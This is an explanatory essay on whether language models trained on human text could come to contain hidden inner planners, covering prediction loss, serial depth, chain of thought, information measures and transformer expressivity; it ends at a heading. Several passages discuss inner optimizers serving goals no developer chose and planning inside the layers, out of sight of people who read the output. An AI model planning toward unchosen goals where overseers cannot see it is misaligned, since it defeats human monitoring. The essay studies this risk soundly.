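# Predicting written reasoning step by step versus simulating a reasoner whose steps are hidden

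## How a language model predicts text and where its reasoning can happen

A language model is a computer program that learns by predicting text. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as neural networks that go through trillions of words, mostly by human authors, and guess at each point what comes next. Training changes the network slightly after each batch of guesses so that later guesses improve. Many of those authors were working something out as they wrote, or had worked it out beforehand, and they wrote down very different amounts of their reasoning. A schoolbook solution shows each line of arithmetic, while the record of a chess game shows only the moves, not what the players considered. AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. One worry in the field is that a network can only become very good at predicting chess records by doing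 some of the players' thinking itself, and that it would then contain something that plans.

### Tokens and prediction loss

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. After "so long and thanks for", the model in the book's example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, with lower probabilities for "your" and "that".

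A language model predicts text in tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. Most common English words are one token each, but words in other languages are split more. For example, the German title of one of Einstein's papers has 12 words and 27 tokens. Each model has a fixed list of tokens. The list for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, has 128,256 entries, according to the tutorial *how llms process text* (2026).

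Once the real next token is known, the guess gets a score. The score is the surprise in bits, the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability that the model gave to the token:

surprise = −log₂ *p*

The loss on a token is 1 bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, 3 bits for 1/8, and zero if the model was certain of it. In the example, the loss on "all" is about 1.2 bits. The model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77, so if "the" comes next, the loss on it is about 0.4 bits. The prediction loss is the average over the tokens of a text, here about 0.8 bits per token. Researchers also call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and sometimes use a different base for the logarithm.

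The score does not depend on how the author arrived at the token. If a long calculation ends in 17 and the model gave 17 a probability of 1/64, the loss is 6 bits. Any change to the network that raises that probability counts as an improvement, whether the network now does the calculation, remembers the answer, or better estimates which numbers tend to end calculations of that kind.

Developers take this number seriously. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the techniques of modern AI are mostly ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. The post gives the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of code from the company's own codebase, kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8, according to figures in *OpenAI publishes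 Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate from the same data, which cover 13 models, that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Prediction is still improving, so any pressure that better prediction puts on a network continues.

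### Layers and the forward pass

The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). The vectors then go through a stack of layers (32 in that model). Lockwood describes two parts of each layer. Self-attention lets the vector at one position take in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network works on each position separately. In a model that predicts from left to right, attention uses only the current and earlier positions. After the last layer, the network uses the vector at the final position to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

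A forward pass is one run through all the layers. Each layer needs the output of the layer below it, so a pass contains a fixed number of serial steps, which are computations that must wait for an earlier result. This number is the same whether the next token is the second half of a common name or the answer to a hard problem.

The network can still do a good deal of computation internally. When a text has lines of a fixed width, predicting the next line break requires some idea of how full the current line is, and the text doesn't include a character count. Researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model, Claude, does this. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* retells the result: the network represents quantities such as the character count as positions along a curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by what amounts to rotating the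 curve. The essay argues that "next-token predictor" names the job that shaped the network but doesn't describe what happens inside it. It compares this with evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, though people don't think about either when they do sums. That seems right, and it rules out the idea that a predictor can only look up which word usually follows which. But it is weak evidence that a network can plan, because counting characters and comparing the count with a line width is a modest computation.

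### In the layers or on the page

To generate text, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. If it picks "all" after "So long and thanks for", it next runs on "So long and thanks for all".

This loop gives reasoning a second place to happen, because each token the network writes goes back in at the bottom of the stack and can pass through all the layers again. Later passes can also use the vectors that the network computed at earlier positions, but each layer gets those only from the layer beneath it. This allows more work in parallel but not a longer chain of steps. In the standard design, a result that has reached the top of the stack can return to the bottom only as a written token.

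Jurafsky and Martin use a problem from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, that illustrates the difference. Herman feeds the birds in December, January and February, half a cup in the morning and half a cup in the afternoon. How many cups does he need? The written solution adds 31, 31 and 28 to get 90 days, adds the two halves to get one cup a day, and multiplies to get 90 cups. A model that writes all this out has to do only a little computation in each pass, because it can read the earlier results from the text. If the model must reply with the number alone, its layers have to compute the days, the daily amount and the product before it produces the first token of the answer, or the network has to arrive at 90 some other way.

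A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Users first got it by putting worked examples in the prompt, which led the model to produce similar steps. Jurafsky and Martin note that current models produce such chains by default. Written reasoning is never wholly separate from reasoning inside the model, since each written step comes out of a forward pass, where some of the work happens. How much a model can do without writing out its reasoning also changes from one generation to the next. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models solve hard problems with no written reasoning.

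While a model trains on human text, it cannot write out its own reasoning. The network receives the whole passage and scores its predictions at every position in a single pass, with a mask that keeps each position from using later tokens, as Raschka explains in *next token prediction*. Its input is always the author's text, never its own predictions. The network can use the 90 days and the one cup to predict the answer if the author wrote them down, but otherwise it has only the preceding text and the computation in its layers. Pachocki's post makes the related observation, according to overfeed.news' summary, that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. In ordinary training, then, any gain from working out an author's unwritten steps has to come from computation inside the network, and the argument from hidden steps to inner planners starts from this fact.

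### Training on text and training on results

Predicting human text is only the first stage of training, called pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin list three more. In instruction tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but only those of good responses to instructions. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses in which a person or another model has judged one better. The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems. The model writes attempts, the program checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely.

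In pretraining, a network does well when it assigns high probability to what a person actually wrote, mistakes included. In this last stage, reinforcement learning, there is no human text to match, and the model learns from experience "rather than via copying training data" (Mueller and Gao, 2026, *Post-training*, university lecture slides). If long chains of thought lead to more correct answers, training favours long chains. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models that use this by writing more before they answer, which spends more computation on the question.

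How to interpret evidence of planning in a language model therefore depends on which training the model has had. A current commercial model has been through all the stages. If it plans, either in its written output or within its layers, it may have learned to do so from being rewarded for results, which planning helps it achieve, so the finding wouldn't show that predicting human text is enough to produce a planner. Base models, which have had only pretraining, provide clearer evidence. Developers do keep the stages separate. For example, Microsoft AI (2026) describes the design of pretraining and reinforcement learning separately for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, whose reinforcement learning ran for many thousands of steps.

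### Planners and inner optimizers

A planner is a process that compares possible courses of action by their expected results and chooses among them. Someone who considers two routes to the station and takes the one with less traffic is planning, while someone who takes the usual road out of habit is not, even if it happens to be the better route. The definition applies wherever the comparison happens. A model that writes out three options with the likely outcome of each, and then picks one, is doing part of its planning in text that anyone can read.

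The inner optimizer is a narrower idea. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Producing good results isn't enough to make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer in this sense, since it searches through settings of the network's weights for those with low loss. It usually finds a network that is more like the bottle cap, but it could also find one that runs its own search. The paper coins the word *mesa-optimizer* for such a network.

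An inner optimizer is a trained network, or part of one, that itself searches for outputs that score well on an objective it represents. This definition is broader than that of Hubinger and colleagues, who mean the whole network and warn against picturing a little agent inside it. The broader definition is useful for language models because one network predicts many authors and might run a search when it predicts some of them but not others.

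In the chess record, a network might predict White's next move by trying out several moves internally, estimating which gives White the best chances, and putting most of the probability on that move. The objective of that search would be for White to win, although training scored only the prediction. Another network might recognise the type of position and give high probability to the moves that players usually make in it. The definition depends on what a network computes internally, and outputs on ordinary positions would not be enough to tell these two apart, because they could produce nearly the same probabilities.

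The worry is that a network trained to predict what people write well enough may come to contain a planner, because people plan and their plans shape their writing. That planner could serve goals that no developer chose, and its planning could happen in the network's layers, where a reader of the output would not see it.

Hubinger and colleagues raise the first half of this point in a short passage on modelling humans. They suggest that predicting human behaviour might require running a process similar to human judgment, including its motives, and that a system able to reason about optimization could probably reuse the same machinery to optimize. They offer no experiment and say their work is speculative.

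Some of the paper's more general considerations favour built-in search, and others favour ready-made rules of thumb. Training has to divide its effort among all the situations the network will meet, while a search at run time can put all its effort into the current one, so search is more useful when the task is more varied. Human text is about as varied as a task can be. But developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it once, which favours rules of thumb. Any limit on how long the network can compute before producing an output also favours them, and a forward pass has such a limit. The paper also predicts that search will come more easily to systems that can store intermediate results and return to them. Written steps let a language model do this. Without them, the model loses most of that ability, and the author's planning is also hardest to see.

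We can't tell from these general considerations how strong the pressure towards an inner planner is. It depends on the text, so we would need to know when predicting a reasoner's words requires redoing the reasoning internally, and how much of what people write is like that.

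## What a text shows of the thinking behind it

Whether a predictor has to redo an author's reasoning depends first on how much of that reasoning is on the page. In worked reasoning, each step takes only a little thought to derive from what is already written. Many authors leave out some of the steps they worked through, but a reader could reconstruct them from the text and common knowledge. In the extreme case, the text gives a bare conclusion with none of the steps. Hidden deliberation is thinking that shaped the text but that the author concealed, misreported or never put into words, so a reader can only guess at it.

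For any of these texts, we can ask how many serial steps separate the visible text from the next token. This number is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, not the total amount of work. A page of a hundred separate one-digit sums takes a lot of work, but each answer is only one step away from the page. Reading eight moves ahead in a chess game requires a chain of steps, because each reply depends on the move before it. The number can change from one word to the next, so a single document often shows worked reasoning in one place and only a conclusion in another.

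### One multiplication, written four ways

Suppose a builder has to cover a floor that is 47 tiles wide and 86 tiles long. The builder might write any of these:

- Worked reasoning: 47 × 86 = 47 × 80 + 47 × 6 = 3,760 + 282 = 4,042
- Skipped steps: 47 × 86 = 3,760 + 282 = 4,042
- Bare conclusion: 47 × 86 = 4,042
- Hidden deliberation: The floor is 47 tiles by 86. Please send 4,500.

For simplicity, suppose each digit is one token. After reading the worked version up to "3,760 + 282 =", a predictor has to predict the first digit of the sum. Even this one digit takes three steps, because it depends on the carries. The tens digits, 6 and 8, add up to 14, so 1 carries. The hundreds digits, 7 and 2, add up to 10 with the carry, so 1 carries again, and the thousands digit goes from 3 to 4.

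In the bare version, the predictor has to take two more steps before those. It first works out four one-digit products (4 × 8, 7 × 8, 4 × 6 and 7 × 6), which it can do in parallel, and then combines them into 3,760 and 282. It therefore needs five steps to get from the page to the first digit of the answer. A rough estimate doesn't settle that digit, since 50 × 80 is 4,000 and the true answer could fall on either side. The last digit takes only one step, because 7 × 6 = 42 determines it, but people write numbers from the left while carries run from the right. The difference between five steps and three is small, but it grows with longer numbers.

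What counts as one step is partly a convention. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) gives the example of someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head. At various points the person holds in mind the carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and the final 765, and could report them. When the same person adds 3 and 4, the 7 comes directly from memory, with no intermediate step to report. So even a person's most detailed working stops at operations that take a second or two, and a network's basic operations differ from these. Step counts are therefore useful for comparing versions of the same text, but not as absolute numbers.

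They also assume that the predictor calculates. There are only 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers, so a network could store them all and retrieve 4,042 in a single step. For two ten-digit numbers there are about 81 quintillion products, which is too many to store.

The order for 4,500 tiles poses a different problem. To reach that number, the builder multiplied, added about a tenth for breakage and rounded up. A reader who knows about tiling can reconstruct some of this, but a more careful tiler would have allowed half as much for breakage and ordered 4,300. The reader can't tell from the message, or work out by arithmetic, which of the two is writing.

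### Missing computation and missing information

This gives two separate reasons why a token can be hard to predict, and the prediction loss splits accordingly:

prediction loss = irreducible uncertainty + computational gap

The computational gap is the part of a predictor's uncertainty that more computation on the visible text could remove, and the irreducible uncertainty is what would remain even with unlimited computation.

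The bare product has no uncertainty if the author multiplies correctly. But a predictor that knows only that the answer has four digits must spread its probability evenly over 9,000 numbers, so its loss over the whole answer is about 13.1 bits. If it also works out that the last digit is 2, the loss falls to 9.8 bits. If it does the whole calculation, the loss is zero, so all 13.1 bits came from calculation the predictor hadn't done.

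If a diary entry begins "I tossed a coin this morning and it came up", a predictor's loss on the next word is one bit, however long it computes. The uncertainty is also one bit, so the gap between the two is zero.

Predicting most text, including worked reasoning, involves both calculation and uncertainty about the author's choices. Some people would calculate 47 × 86 as 50 × 86 minus 3 × 86, or 4,300 − 258. If one author in eight does it that way, that choice carries 3 bits of surprise, which no calculation can remove. Writing out the steps leaves less to calculate between one piece of text and the next, but adds uncertainty about which steps the author will choose.

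The split has an exact form in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020). Let *X* be the text so far and *Y* what comes next, and let *V* be the set of predictors available, for example every possible setting of the weights in a given network. The lowest average loss that any predictor in *V* can reach is

H_V(Y | X) = min over *f* in *V* of the average of −log₂ *f*(Y | X)

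Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging *V* never raises H_V(Y | X), and that if *V* contains every possible predictor, it equals H(Y | X), the ordinary entropy that Claude Shannon defined in 1948. This entropy is the irreducible uncertainty, and the computational gap is H_V(Y | X) − H(Y | X). A real network usually does somewhat worse than it would with the best setting of its weights, because training is imperfect and some facts were missing from its training data. So we can't attribute all of the measured loss above H(Y | X) to a lack of computation.

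### Usable information, logical depth and epiplexity

The partial products in the builder's note follow from 47 and 86, so in Shannon's theory they add no information about the answer beyond what the two factors carry. They still help a predictor with limited computation a great deal. Xu and colleagues capture this with *usable information*, which is the drop in H_V when the predictor sees an additional input. Their example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. With unlimited computation, a reader could work out the opponent's plans from the messages, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing. Decrypting the messages creates usable information but adds none in Shannon's sense, and written reasoning steps do the same on a small scale.

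Usable information can be measured in practice. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) does this by training or fine-tuning one model with the input and another without it, then comparing their losses in bits. The same comparison would measure how much the written steps of a multiplication help a given network predict the product, if both models saw the two factors and only one also saw the partial products.

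*Logical depth*, which the physicist Charles Bennett defined in 1988, comes closer to counting steps. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, restates it as the computation needed to produce an object from a nearly minimal description of it. A random string is shallow because its shortest description is the string itself, which a program only has to copy out. A million zeros are shallow too. A complete list of the best moves in a class of chess endgames is plausibly deep, because its description is short (the rules of chess and an instruction to search) but takes a long time to follow. Formally, an object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in less than time *d* is at least *s* bits longer than it needs to be. Those extra bits are ad hoc assumptions, like a stored table of answers.

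Bennett also defines an object *y* as deep relative to *x* if every nearly minimal program that computes *y* from *x* runs slowly. If *x* is the visible text and *y* is the continuation, this is close to the serial-steps test, although Bennett mostly considers total running time, while a forward pass limits the number of serial steps.

Bennett notes that depth measures an object's most plausible history, which may not be its actual one. A student who copies 4,042 from a neighbour has written the same thing as a student who worked it out, so their answers have the same depth. Some objects, such as exam questions, set off a long computation in whoever reads them but contain no evidence that anyone has done it. Bennett calls these objects *ambitious*.

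Logical depth is hard to use in practice because no one can prove in general that a shallow object is shallow. In *Computational Depth*, Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues define a simpler related measure: the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a time limit, minus the length of the shortest program that produces it with no limit. This difference, in bits, is the nearest thing to a computational gap for a single string.

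None of these measures tells us whether a network trained on a text will learn to close the gap. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, address this. They consider all programs that can predict some data within a time limit *T*, and pick the program *P* with the smallest total of two lengths, both in bits:

length of *P* + average loss of *P* on the data

The first term is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure the observer had to learn to predict as well as it did. A crude way to estimate it is to plot a network's loss during training and take the area between the curve and its final level. The second term is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to this observer, including any gap it couldn't close.

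A large computational gap isn't enough to make training produce anything, because there may be almost no structure to learn. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short secret seed into a long string that looks random. If the seed is 100 bits and the output is a million, the Shannon entropy is only 100 bits, so nearly all of the loss is computational gap. Finzi and colleagues prove that if such a generator is secure, its output has almost no learnable structure, and no predictor with a realistic time limit can do noticeably better than guessing. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a hash, a scrambled fingerprint of a text, printed before the text itself. Training can't realistically close that gap either.

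Their experiments with cellular automata show the same thing on a small scale. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells that all update at once, with each cell's new colour depending on its own old colour and those of its two neighbours. The researchers gave language models a starting row and trained them to predict the row after 48 updates. Each update depends on the one before, so simulating the automaton directly always takes 48 serial steps, but the models' results varied with the rule. Under rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, there was little to learn and the loss quickly reached its minimum. The models failed entirely on rule 30. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the researchers used more computation, and the models learned a lot of structure. The number of steps in the original process can therefore be a poor guide to how hard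 its result is to predict. The difficulty depends on the shortest method a limited predictor can find, and on whether it can find part of one.

I would expect much human reasoning to resemble rule 54 more than rule 30, since people themselves have limited time and

 memory, but nobody has measured this.

The order of a text also affects how hard it is to predict. Multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard, so a page that gives the primes first is far easier to predict than one that gives the product first, although the Shannon information is identical. Finzi and colleagues tested a milder case with a large collection of Lichess chess games. One set of models saw the moves and then the final position, which is simple to work out from the moves. Another set saw the final position first and had to predict the moves that led to it. The second order was harder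 to predict, and models with enough computation also absorbed more structure from it. With little computation there was no difference. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the harder order forces models to form a richer representation of the board. That is plausible, but the experiment measured only how much the models learned. It doesn't show what they learned or whether any of them planned.

### Proofs, essays and bluffs

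A polished proof gives worked reasoning about why a theorem is true, but it skips most of the steps that led someone to the proof. A trained reader can check each line against the ones before it, yet a line such as "consider the following polynomial" may introduce something that no earlier line called for. The mathematician may have found that polynomial after a month of failed attempts. Checking that it works takes a few steps, while finding it could take thousands. Antunes and colleagues also have a measure of this gap, the difference between how hard a string is to recognise and how hard it is to produce.

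The false starts can't be recovered from the proof, because many different histories could have ended in it. A predictor can do without them if it has some way to give the proof's polynomial a high probability, whether through search or through memory of a similar proof.

The mathematician may not be able to give the history either. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, quote Henri Poincaré's recollection that a key idea about a class of functions came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, seemingly unprepared by his earlier thoughts. Ericsson and Simon are sceptical of such stories, which people often tell years afterwards. They cite experiments from the 1930s in which people talked aloud while solving geometry problems and block puzzles. The transcripts showed gradual progress or trial and error, even when the solver felt that the answer had come from nowhere. The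 laboratory evidence seems better than the anecdotes, though a block puzzle is very different from Poincaré's problem.

An essay that states its conclusion first presents its steps in the wrong order for a predictor. If it opens with "The council should close the bridge", the reasons come too late to help predict that sentence. If the inspection report and the repair costs had come first, the conclusion might have followed in one step. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes the general mismatch: people usually know their goal before they settle on an argument or a phrasing, while a model in training has to predict each token from the ones before it. Once the conclusion is on the page, the rest of the essay is easier to predict, but still not trivial. The writer picked arguments that lead to closing the bridge, and to predict which ones, the model has to work backwards from that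 goal, much as the chess models had to work backwards from the final position.

A negotiator who bluffs is deliberately concealing something. Suppose the owner of a boat writes, "I have another offer at 30,000, so I can't go any lower," when there is no other offer and the owner would take 26,000. If the buyer holds at 27,000, whether the owner accepts depends on the owner's lowest price. Someone with enough computing power could work out the opponent's plans from the encrypted messages in the example from Xu and colleagues, but the boat owner's lowest price can't be worked out from the message alone, because an owner with a real offer could have written the same words.

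Still, the earlier messages contain clues, such as how quickly the owner came down from 35,000. Suppose the best possible prediction from the whole exchange is a 90% chance that the owner accepts. The irreducible uncertainty is then about 0.47 bits, and no predictor can get its average loss below that, however well it reasons. A predictor that can't use the clues and stays at even odds loses 1 bit, which is 0.53 bits more. To close that gap, it might have to work out what owners with and without another offer would each do, which involves some reasoning about the owner's plans.

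### Sincere explanations that miss the cause

People can give an honest but wrong account of their thinking. In one study by Nisbett and Wilson, 52 shoppers looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

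In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to influence their answers to later questions. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for instance, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the rate of the intended answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

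Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain their behaviour using shared ideas about what usually causes what, without consulting any memory of what went on in their minds. In the study that best supports this, students read a sad passage from a novel, with or without certain descriptive details. The details made no measurable difference to how moved the readers were. Yet readers who had seen the details said these had increased the passage's emotional effect, and readers who hadn't seen them predicted almost exactly the same thing. Since people could give this account without having had the experience, it probably doesn't come from the experience.

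For a predictor, then, the explanation and the choice are separate problems. It can predict "the knit was finer" from general knowledge of what shoppers say about stockings, but reproducing that reasoning would not help it predict the choice. The four pairs were identical, so comparing their quality gives each a probability of one in four and a loss of 2 bits. A predictor that had learned the preference for the right-hand side would do better without comparing the stockings.

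Nisbett and Wilson name several limits of their studies. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also say their results don't show that people could never report accurately.

Ericsson and Simon build their reply on that last point. In their model, people can report what they are attending to or were attending to a moment ago. Asking them some time later why they did something encourages them to theorise instead. Some questions in the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed could not be answered from memory, such as how people would have reacted under different conditions. Reports given during a task are much more reliable. In a card-sorting experiment where people stated their rule on each trial, they put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

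Both pairs of authors discuss an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging as a hint. Most then soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned the hint when he questioned them. Some had earlier seen a useless hint, and all of them credited that one. Ericsson and Simon point out that the people who failed to report the hint were those for whom the solution had come in a single step, while everyone who described several steps did mention it. On their reading, the first group had no intermediate result in mind to report.

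Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon less than the titles of their papers suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe intermediate results, and Ericsson and Simon accept that people can invent explanations afterwards. On either view, a transcript of someone thinking aloud is much better evidence of the steps than an explanation written later, which is what most published reasoning is.

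Even people who think aloud leave out some of their steps. With practice, people stop being aware of the intermediate steps of a skill, so an expert has less to report than a beginner. Ericsson and Simon also found that people tend to fall silent when a task becomes very demanding. A predictor therefore has the most steps to fill in at the hardest parts of the task, where the transcript records the least.

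## Copying a planner one written step at a time

If an author writes out every step, a language model can reproduce a long plan while computing only a small part of it at a time. The model predicts a step, adds it to its input and then predicts the next one. Together, these predictions can carry out a search that no single pass through the model performs.

### A search on six towns

Take a map of six towns called Ash, Birch, Cove, Dale, Elm and Ford. Five roads join them: Ash–Birch, Ash–Cove, Birch–Dale, Cove–Elm and Elm–Ford. A traveller in Ash wants to reach Ford and searches depth-first, which means following one road as far as it goes before trying another. At each town the traveller picks the alphabetically first neighbour not yet visited. If there is none, the traveller writes "stuck" and goes back to the town before. The notes read:

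Ash, Birch, Dale, stuck, Birch, stuck, Ash, Cove, Elm, Ford

Suppose each word is one token, and the network is given the list of roads, the goal and the notes so far. It has nine words to predict after the opening "Ash".

| Last word so far | What the pass has to find | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | Birch and Cove are both new, and Birch comes first | Birch |
| Birch | Ash is in the notes already, Dale is not | Dale |
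| Dale | The only road leads back to Birch | stuck |
| stuck | The word before the first "Dale" | Birch |
| Birch | Ash and Dale are both in the notes | stuck |
| stuck | The word before the first "Birch" | Ash |
| Ash | Birch is in the notes, Cove is not | Cove |
| Cove | Ash is in the notes, Elm is not | Elm |
| Elm | Cove is in the notes, Ford is not | Ford |

Most of these passes pick out the roads from the current town, cross off the towns already in the notes and take the first that remains. A map of 600 towns would have more roads to check, but a wide enough network could check them in parallel, so the chain of dependent steps would not get longer.

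The network can make all nine predictions without working out that Birch leads nowhere. The first pass predicts Birch, a bad choice, because this traveller always tries Birch first. The notes record the failure, and a later pass uses that record to predict Cove.

Without the notes, the network would have to immediately name Cove as the first town on the route. Its layers would have to work out that Cove leads to Ford, for instance by tracing back from Ford to Elm and from Elm to Cove. That is easy here, but a longer route would take more computation.

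In training, the notes are always the traveller's own, so the network runs this search only when it generates text and its own predictions become the notes. A mistake then stays in the notes, and later passes build on it. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a run of 100 steps has only about a 37% chance of containing no mistakes. Notes with dead ends in them do contain examples of turning back, but turning back from a dead end isn't the same as noticing that one has misread the map.

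### Why a longer prompt adds no depth

To count serial steps, let one layer be one step. A layer contains several operations that depend on each other, but their number is fixed. Since each layer takes its input only from the one beneath it, a chain of dependent steps in a network with *L* layers has at most *L* links:

serial depth of one predicted token ≤ *L*

This limit is the same for prompts of 10 and 10,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so the longer prompt requires 320,000 vector updates instead of 320, but they still happen in 32 rounds.

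When the network generates text, each token it writes lets the chain go through the stack again. Over *n* generated tokens this gives

serial depth ≤ *nL*

The nine predictions on the map could therefore use a chain of up to 288 layers. Some safety arguments depend on the difference between these two limits, because a plan that needs more than *L* serial steps would have to pass through the written text.

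The second limit is an upper bound that few texts would approach. A chain of this length has to pass through the tokens, and one Llama token carries at most 17 bits, far less than a vector inside the network. The extra depth is useful only if the written words carry an intermediate result. A row of dots would not be enough, because the network's program could supply the dots in advance and no computation would have to wait for them.

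The depth a search requires can also be much smaller than its number of steps. Suppose a network has room to store a fact about every pair of towns. In one round it could combine roads into connections two roads long, in the next it could combine those into connections of up to four roads, and after ten rounds it would have covered routes of up to 1,024 roads. The traveller needs about a thousand steps for the longest of these routes, but a parallel method needs about ten rounds, each of which might take a few layers.

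### What fixed-depth transformers can compute

Engineers call the stacked design of attention and feed-forward layers a transformer. Theorists ask which yes-or-no problems a transformer of fixed depth could solve for inputs of every length *n*, given the best possible weights. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the answers, which mostly come from comparing transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. The depth of a circuit is its longest path from input to output, so it corresponds to serial steps. Five classes of problem matter here:

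- AC⁰: problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. The number of gates may grow only polynomially, that is, no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
- TC⁰: the same, with additional gates that report whether most of their inputs are 1.
- NC¹: problems for circuits of polynomial size whose depth grows with the logarithm of *n* and whose gates take at most two inputs.
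- L: problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log *n*.
- P: problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

Each class contains the one before it. A transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps, and whose internal numbers have about log *n* bits, can solve only problems in TC⁰. That precision is just enough to represent positions and counts in the text.

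Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this changes if the transformer may first write *t*(*n*) intermediate tokens. Let CoT(*t*) be the problems it can then solve. They prove

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ SPACE(*t* + log *n*)

and, ignoring logarithmic factors, that CoT(*t*) also lies within TIME(*t*² + *n*²). TIME and SPACE are the problems a Turing machine can solve within that many steps or that much memory. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time.

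| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Only problems in L |
| About *n* | Every problem a finite-state machine can solve, and nothing beyond roughly *n*² time |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly P |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Such a machine can track a ball hidden under one of five cups through a series of swaps.

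In the proof that *t* tokens can replace *t* machine steps, the tokens work much like the traveller's notes. The transformer has no tape, so each token it writes records what the machine did at one step, including which way it moved. To recover the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the moves so far, finds the last time the machine was at that position and copies the symbol the machine wrote then.

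Matching the places is the hard part, because attention produces averages rather than sums. At position *i* the network has the total *x* only as *x*/*i*, so equal totals have different values at different positions. To fix this, Merrill and Sabharwal form the list (*x*/*i*, 1/*i*, −*x*/*i*, −1/*i*) and scale it to length one, which cancels the *i*. Two such lists have an inner product of exactly 1 when their totals are equal, so attention can find the match.

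This construction needs an idealised network in which attention spreads evenly over the best matches and ignores everything else, no position attends to itself, and a chosen part of a vector can be normalised separately. The upper limits hold with or without the last two of these features. The theorems also concern what some setting of the weights could do, and don't show that training would find that setting.

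A chain of only log *n* tokens adds very little. Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete problem on which it would help, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report a tighter limit, that such a transformer can still solve only problems in TC⁰. This limit is plausible because there are few possible chains. With *k* different tokens, there are *k* to the power log₂ *n* chains of length log₂ *n*, or *n* to the power log₂ *k*, which is a polynomial number. A shallow circuit can test all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the transformer would have written. The tokens within each finished chain can also be checked in parallel, just as training can score a whole passage in one pass.

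Other work reached similar conclusions from different starting points. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chain of thought lets transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) assume that the network stores each number in a fixed number of bits, regardless of the input length *n*. Without intermediate tokens, their transformers can solve only problems in AC⁰. With *T* intermediate tokens and vectors whose length grows with log *n*, they can compute anything a circuit of *T* gates can.

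Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. One was modular addition, which suits parallel computation and needs only a single layer in its simplest case. The others were composing permutations (as in the game with the cups), squaring a number repeatedly and evaluating a circuit. On these three, transformers that answered directly needed many layers or failed altogether, while those that wrote out the steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers. The researchers trained small networks on large amounts of artificial data for each task, so the results are better evidence for the theory about depth than for what a commercial model can do.

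### Filler tokens and looped networks

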